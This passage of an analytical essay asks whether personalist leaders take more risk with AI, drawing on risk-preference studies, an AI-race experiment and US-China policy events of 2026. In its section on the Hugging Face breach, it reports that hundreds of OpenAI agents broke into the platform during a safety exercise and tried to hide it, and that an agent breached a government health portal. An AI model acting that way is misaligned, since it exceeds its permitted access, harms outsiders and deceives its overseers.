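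Suppose that personalist leaders' taste for force is, on average, one standard deviation (a standard measure of spread) above that of other leaders. If the general factor made up 61% of both the taste for force and the taste for technical danger, the two would have a correlation of 0.61, and personalist leaders' taste for technical danger would be roughly 0.61 standard deviations above that of other leaders. If the correlation were only 0.1, like those between single measures, the gap would be roughly 0.1, and we could infer almost nothing about a leader's taste for technical danger from regime type. The higher figure is optimistic because it assumes that we could measure both tastes without error.

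*General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (Asp, Abed and Millroth, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the higher figure. The researchers asked 760 people about 19 kinds of risky behaviour. On its own, a person's general liking for risk predicted how often they took risks, but it added nothing once other traits were included. Impulsivity was the strongest predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.34, followed by sensation seeking at 0.20 and attitude to health risks at 0.19.

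Risk-taking can still carry over from one area to another. Impulsivity helped to predict four of the five narrower groups of behaviour that Asp and colleagues examined, so an impulsive person may well be careless in several parts of his life. A ruler who invades on a whim might also approve an untested AI system on a whim. But we have much less reason to expect that of a ruler who plans his wars coolly because he likes what force can achieve.

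*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* lists as an open question whether risk preference is a single trait or varies by area. None of the areas in these studies closely resembles war or the control of a dangerous technology, and the people studied were not heads of state. The history of dictators doesn't settle the question either. Mao, a former rebel who fought abroad, also launched the Great Leap Forward, while Hitler reportedly disliked the thought of an uncontrollable nuclear reaction. A ruler's record with dams, vaccines or power stations is probably a better guide to how he would treat AI than the number of disputes he has started.

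### Leaders who want to control everything

Apart from any risk of punishment, a personalist leader might be more cautious about AI because a machine that could stop obeying him would be a new kind of rival. He has spent his career making sure that nobody can act without him. His rule depends on that control in a way that an elected prime minister's does not, since she expects to hand over power one day.

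Some psychological research supports this. Weber and colleagues cite a finding that managers treat gambling, where they can't affect the odds, differently from risks they can reduce through skill or information. Risks seem smaller to people who think they can manage them. A ruler who regarded advanced AI as uncontrollable would therefore see it as more dangerous than a war, in which he at least commands one of the armies.

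But the effect is the same when the control is an illusion. A man whose ministers always obey him may assume that his engineers can make a computer obey him too, especially if the engineers are too frightened to correct him. He may also want AI because it would help him control people, by watching officials who might plot against him. His liking for control would then make AI seem both more useful and less risky to him.

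The fear of losing control could also lead him to forbid one kind of AI and rush another into use. He could be cautious about AI that threatens censorship without being cautious about catastrophic accidents. For example, he might ban systems that talk freely to citizens but let an untested one run his air defences, if he thought of that system as a weapon and not as something with aims of its own.

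### An experiment with an imaginary AI race

Fear of a rival doesn't depend on an unusual personality, so researchers can study it with ordinary people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired participants online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. Each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps.

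Unsafe also paid better straight away. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

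At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. Players who lost the race faced no such risk. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, someone who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

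The table compares what each player could expect to earn in a game of average length, nine rounds, with what people did. It covers the 338 participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's main regressions.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Expected earnings if both always play Safe | Expected earnings if both always play Unsafe | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
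| 60% | 105 | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

At the two higher levels of risk, both players would have earned far more by staying safe together. They still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting any data, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found practically no difference. They added the 10% group after the first participants didn't behave as their original model predicted. The 10% group chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others, so players weren't entirely indifferent to danger.

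They had also expected people who liked risk to choose Unsafe more often. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 units to a coin toss for either 2 or 70. The choice of gamble did not predict what people did in the race. Those who picked riskier gambles chose Unsafe slightly less often, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

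This is a problem for an explanation based on temperament. Willingness to gamble for money did not carry over to another game for money a few minutes later, so it would be surprising if willingness to use force carried over reliably to decisions about AI. But a single choice among gambles is a poor measure of character, and a better measure might have predicted more.

### What the players responded to

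Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that players made after the first round. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of choosing Unsafe. The clearest pattern was that people copied their rivals. In the fullest version of the analysis, for a player who had chosen Safe himself, a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). That would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%.

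The coefficient for being one step further ahead was −0.296 (p = 0.048). A player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe would have a chance of about 57% if he were one step further behind. This is the evidence for the paper's title, but it applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients for the other situations gives a different picture:

| Previous round | Coefficient for being one step further ahead |
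|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −0.296 |
| The player chose Safe and the rival Unsafe | −0.078 |
| The player chose Unsafe and the rival Safe | +0.170 |
| Both played Unsafe | +0.205 |

A positive coefficient means that the player who was ahead was more likely to choose Unsafe. People are often ahead because they have been choosing Unsafe, which may explain the last two rows. In simpler versions of the analysis, where race position has the same effect in every situation, the coefficient for race position was slightly positive. In the full version, it is no longer statistically significant if the player's first move is left out (−0.238, p = 0.113). The data therefore do not support a claim as strong as "falling behind drives unsafe development."

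The evidence that players respond to their rival is more convincing, though it weakens in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more inclined towards Unsafe than others. The coefficient for the rival's last Unsafe choice falls to 0.282 and just misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057), as does the coefficient for race position (−0.286, p = 0.064). Some of the apparent reaction to the rival may therefore be a difference between reckless and careful pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race, so their coefficients don't isolate the effect of a single move.

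The experiment also does not measure fear. A player who is behind can catch a safe rival only by choosing Unsafe, and a player without any feelings about losing could work that out. The difference between fear and calculation may not matter much for predicting what a government will do. It matters more for changing its behaviour, because reassuring words might calm a frightened leader but would do little for one who has correctly calculated that he will lose.

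### How far the experiment applies to governments

In the experiment, only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the setback did not harm the rival. At the highest level of risk, a player could therefore earn more by losing on purpose. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, he could choose Safe once and Unsafe from then on, which left him half a step behind. He gave up the prize but kept about 16.6 units on average, compared with 6.8 if he always chose Unsafe.

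If the accident were shared, coming second would offer no protection. We can't tell from the experiment whether people would then become more careful, because their own Unsafe choices would endanger everyone, or more reckless, because holding back would no longer keep them safe.

Every participant also had a rival, so there is no comparison group of people developing the same technology alone. We can see that players responded to what their rivals did, but not how much less risk they would have taken without a rival. Earlier research on contests suggests that competition often affects risk-taking. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise it as showing that people often take greater risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the reward, although the results vary with the details of the contest.

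The participants, whose average age was 28, were also playing for a few pounds, with no advisers and no country to protect. A head of government has far more to lose and can take months over a decision. That could make him more careful than the players, but his fear of a rival could also be much stronger, since losing a game doesn't put anyone at another country's mercy.

### Which mechanism separates regimes

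Fear of a rival explains risk-taking in AI with little adjustment. The explanation requires only that a leader has a competitor, expects to suffer if the competitor wins, and thinks that taking more risk will help him keep up. It applies whether or not he intends harm, and whether or not anyone could punish him for an accident. Saddam Hussein's fear of unmatched American power is a close parallel.

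The same conditions can hold in any regime. A dictator may worry that a stronger neighbour will overthrow him, and a president may worry that voters will blame her for losing the race. Either worry makes a rival's victory worse for the leader. Politicians who promise to beat China at AI may be thinking of foreign danger or the next election. A country's position in the race and its rival's last move may predict its behaviour better than its form of government does.

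Leaders' temperament could make regimes differ in the risks they take with AI only if two conditions hold. Personalist politics must select people who like risk itself, not just people who think force works, and their liking for risk must extend to dangerous technology. The evidence from former rebels gives the first condition some support, though rebels were about as dangerous in other regimes as in extreme autocracies. The psychological evidence on the second is mixed, and suggests that even if a taste for force carries over to technology, it will be much weaker there.

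A country's regime type may still affect how much other countries fear it. Players in the experiment saw each other's choices and progress after every round, so a player who switched to Safe could expect the rival to notice. Governments see much less of each other's AI projects, and a closed regime's are especially hard to observe. If a dictator slowed down for safety but kept his programme secret, a democratic rival might keep racing because it couldn't see that the danger had shrunk.

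## Checking the predictions against conduct in 2026

In 2026, leaders in the United States and China heard many public warnings about AI, and several accidents tested how companies and governments would react. The table lists a prediction from each of the four mechanisms and, in the last column, an observation that would count against it.

| Mechanism | What it predicts for AI | What would count against it |
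|---|---|---|
| Escape from punishment | After an accident that people can trace to them, constrained leaders become more careful and personalist leaders don't | Constrained leaders stay just as relaxed |
| Poor information | Leaders whose officials fear them act as if the danger were small, until they learn otherwise | A leader hears the warnings and carries on unchanged |
| Temperament | Leaders with a taste for risk press ahead whatever the rival does | They are no bolder about AI than other leaders |
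| Fear of a rival | Leaders in every regime refuse to slow down alone, and agree only to measures that cost them no ground | A leader with a close rival slows down first |

### How to class China and the United States

Weeks's classification of China as a machine doesn't cover the years since 1999. *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, provides a widely used later measure of personalism. It scores dictatorships year by year on eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controls appointments and the security services, and whether he purges officers. The scores stop in 2010, two years before Xi Jinping became party leader.

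Xi looks personalist on questions of that kind. He ended the presidential term limit, and in 2022 he began a third term as party leader with allies filling the Politburo's Standing Committee. In October 2025 the party expelled General He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. Three months later the defence ministry announced an investigation of another vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia.

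A leader can gather a lot of power and still be removable. Khrushchev had defeated his main rivals by 1958, and his colleagues removed him six years later. Outsiders don't know whether Xi's colleagues could combine against him, so the predictions have to be checked under both classifications.

The index has no score for the United States because it covers only dictatorships. Frantz and Wright, with Andrea Kendall-Taylor, have a separate measure for elected leaders, based on how far a leader's party existed to serve him personally before he took office. The evidence for President Trump is mixed. He didn't found the Republican Party, but he had never held office in it before he became its candidate.

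The United States is still a constrained regime, since voters and Congress can punish a president. Trump has less to fear from them than a first-term president would, because the constitution bars him from a third term, but his party can still lose elections. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. From January the House could therefore impeach him without Republican votes, though removing him would take two-thirds of the Senate.

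### Company heads as decision-makers

Scholars of war could usually assume that a head of government, or someone who answered to him, decided whether to fight. Company heads have so far made most of the decisions about what advanced AI to train, how long to test it and when to release it. Presidents have mostly decided whether to stop them, and a president who lets them proceed also accepts a risk.

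Company heads have audiences of their own. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. The directors had the formal power to remove him, but people with a stake in the company's growth had more power in practice.

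Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, holds most of the votes at Meta, so its directors can't remove him against his will. In Weeks's terms he is closer to a boss, while Altman is closer to the head of a machine. If leaders who can escape punishment take more risks in companies, as Weeks thinks they do in war, Zuckerberg should be the more reckless developer. The best-documented accident of 2026 happened at OpenAI, but this is weak evidence against the prediction, because a company with more capable systems has more opportunities to cause harm even if its chief executive is careful.

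Private companies also build most of China's leading models, but the Communist Party can overrule them much more easily than an American president can overrule Altman. Treating Xi as China's final decision-maker therefore makes more sense than treating Trump as America's. This makes the two countries harder to compare, because a difference between them might come from who makes the decision rather than who can punish him.

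### The Hugging Face breach and the pauses

In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They tried to conceal the break-in, according to a Reuters report summarised by the US government broadcaster VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI wanted either breach. These incidents are small examples of the hazard externality, because the harm fell on outsiders who had no say in how OpenAI ran its systems.

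Attribution worked fairly well, since OpenAI concluded within about ten days of the attack that its own agents were probably responsible. But the evidence pointed to a company rather than to any politician's decision, as one would expect after a limited accident, so the breach put much more pressure on Altman than on Trump.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed down for a time. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in late September that it would stop training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes a September announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a precautionary slowdown. Altman wrote that month that "no amount of American competitive pressure should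 justify recklessness".

These pauses contradict the strictest version of the rival explanation, in which nobody with a competitor ever slows down first. Amodei made his announcement while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. The pauses fit a milder version better, because they lasted weeks, and a developer who leads by months can pause that long and stay ahead. Amodei also wanted the United States and its partners to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", so that they would have time to be careful.

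Altman and Amodei announced their restraint within weeks of each other, which resembles how players in the racing experiment copied their rivals. They may equally have been reacting to the same accidents, or to their own staff. One Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest that month, and ABC News reports that another put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at 10%. Employees who can resign publicly are a kind of domestic audience, and in this case they wanted more caution.

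In November Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and restrictions on advanced models that fail safety requirements, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). A company head who fears losing ground has good reason to prefer a rule that also binds his competitors.

### Trump's dismissal and the White House accord

CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that in mid-September Trump called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and said only China was happy about it. On 24 September, as he prepared to meet Xi in Washington, he said he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, "exactly where it is". Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as adding that China's position was the same.

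Five days later, Trump signed an accord with six companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump had ridiculed the danger roughly two weeks before signing.

Public opinion may have contributed to this, since a constrained leader who expected punishment would behave in much the same way. In a poll of 2,140 American adults that ended the day before the signing, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it. Congressional elections were five weeks away.

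The accord was also easy to agree to, though, because it sets no speed limit and the companies were willing to sign. A president with nothing to fear from voters might have signed it too, if only for the ceremony. The Democrats' victory in November does not show that voters punished Trump over AI, since they had many other reasons to vote for Democrats.

His later conduct suggests the pressure had limited effect. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he called the technology "almost completely good", but said some bad elements needed watching. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also quotes his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

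The accord did lead to some further steps. Officials met the six companies on 3 December and announced dates for several commitments, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for internal controls in place.
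- By the same date, it "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

A board committee with real powers would give a company head a new domestic audience. How much this matters depends on what the committee can do to him. At Meta, the committee would review the company head's conduct but couldn't dismiss him.

Trump's behaviour is hard to explain by poor information. American newspapers covered the warnings prominently, and Altman and other AI executives attended his state dinner for Xi. He publicly rejected the warnings he had heard. He may have thought the danger was negligible, or real but less important than beating China. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment favours the second reading. She told CBS News that American officials consider AI risky, but that their main concern about China is technological competition.

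### Congress and the fear of losing

Members of Congress disagreed about which mistake to punish. Some Democrats asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess so that they could pass safeguards. He replied that rushing rules into law would make the country "lose the race to China". Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would prefer them to be American. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wanted Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

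A president who depends on politicians like Johnson and Cruz may expect more trouble for losing the AI race than for allowing an accident. Allies like these make a constrained leader bolder, as Admiral Anaya did in Argentina in 1982. Democrats will run both chambers of Congress from January and may press Trump harder to be careful, though some of them will also worry about China.

These statements are good evidence that American politicians find the rival argument useful, but weaker evidence of fear. A politician who opposed regulation for other reasons, such as its cost to companies in his state, could say the same things about China.

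### Xi's warnings and Beijing's refusal to slow down

Xi sounded much more worried about AI than Trump did. In June he warned of a "loss of control", and in July he called on countries to keep AI under human control. He repeated that call at the White House in September. According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he said much the same to Trump in Shenzhen.

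His government nevertheless rejected calls to slow development. Wang told CBS News that Beijing regards the idea as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance". After Amodei called for slower development and a large lead for democracies, China's foreign ministry complained about "narratives of threat". Both responses fit the prediction about rivals well, since a government that is behind has an obvious reason to refuse a slowdown proposed by someone who wants to keep it behind.

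Xi's statements in 2026 don't fit well with the simplest version of the idea that leaders are poorly informed. He has heard that people could lose control of AI, as one might expect given that Chinese experts have access to his government. But his statements don't show whether he would also hear about a dangerous failure inside a Chinese laboratory.

Xi may also mean censorship when he talks about control. China gives up little by sounding responsible, and it may impress governments that dislike American policy.

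Horowitz and Stam's work on leaders' backgrounds gives a rough test of temperament. Xi spent about three years in uniform from 1979, as secretary to a senior defence official, and never saw combat. Trump didn't serve. China has long scored −7, just inside their category of extreme autocracies, so their results suggest that Xi should be more willing than Trump to use force. There was no sign in 2026 that he was bolder about AI, but a desk job more than forty years ago is weak evidence of anyone's taste for risk.

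### What came of the bilateral talks

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the Washington summit that followed, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked what would happen if AI agents accidentally got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government could convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. The American crews signalling to the submarine B-59 had a similar problem in showing that their signals were not an attack.

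At first, the channel was only an open line between the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff (Yang, 2026, *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*). The two sides still had to define an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, US officials could have a direct line to Beijing but not know of any incidents to report.

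Chinese commentators had asked for more. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested that the November talks should define a major risk and a serious loss of control. It also proposed deadlines for reporting incidents, with consequences for a side that failed to report. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they both favoured safeguards "at least on a minimal basis", according to the Czech account in iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Asked what that meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions.

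Bessent said the main result was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA notes that this understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The arrangement could reduce the risk of accidental war, but it does not affect how carefully companies develop new systems.

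Bessent had also said before the summit that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would bear directly on accidents. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* dated the next formal round of the dialogue to 27 November. An agreed definition of an incident, or a duty to report one, would be much better evidence of restraint than a meeting between officials.

Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Kyle Chan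 of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in that lead made him more willing to talk.

So far, both governments have cooperated where they had to give up little. Governments that feared a rival would do this, but so would governments that were indifferent to the danger. The incident channel is some evidence against indifference, since governments that didn't care about AI accidents would have had less reason to ask for one.

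### What two countries and a few months can show

If Xi is a personalist leader, the war finding predicts that China will take more risks with AI than the United States. If China is still a machine, the finding predicts little difference, because machines started disputes no more often than democracies did. In 2026 neither government was willing to slow development. That is consistent with China being a machine, but also with Xi being a personalist leader if the mechanisms from war don't affect risk-taking with AI.

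A clearer result would not have proved much either. Even if regime type had no effect, the more personalist of two countries would be the more reckless one half the time. The more personalist country would have to be the more reckless one in all five of five independent pairs before the probability of this happening by chance fell below 5%. The United States and China also differ in their position in the race, their access to chips and their companies' freedom from the state, and any of these could affect how much risk they take.

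Differences in openness distort the comparison further. The best-known accidents of 2026 came from American companies, but those companies have some of the most capable systems, and the American press reports on them. Counting known accidents could therefore make the more secretive country look safer.

The accidents were also limited to security breaches suffered by outsiders, so how companies reacted is weak evidence of how a leader would behave if he believed his own life was at risk. The pauses were recent and short, and a company that stops for a few weeks may work faster afterwards to catch up.

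| Mechanism | What the 2026 record fits | What it contradicts | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from punishment | Trump signed a voluntary accord shortly before an election, while the public was worried | Nothing clearly, though his limited response suggests that the threat was weak | Whether Xi has less to fear, and what either would do after a national disaster |
| Poor information | Little | The idea that Xi is unaware of the general danger, or that open debate ensures a president will believe warnings | Whether news of a specific failure would reach either leader |
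| Temperament | Little | Nothing clearly | Whether a leader who likes risk would continue after his rival had slowed down |
| Fear of a rival | Both governments refused to slow down and agreed mainly to cheap measures | The claim that no developer with a rival will slow down first | Whether either government would slow down if it could see the other doing so |
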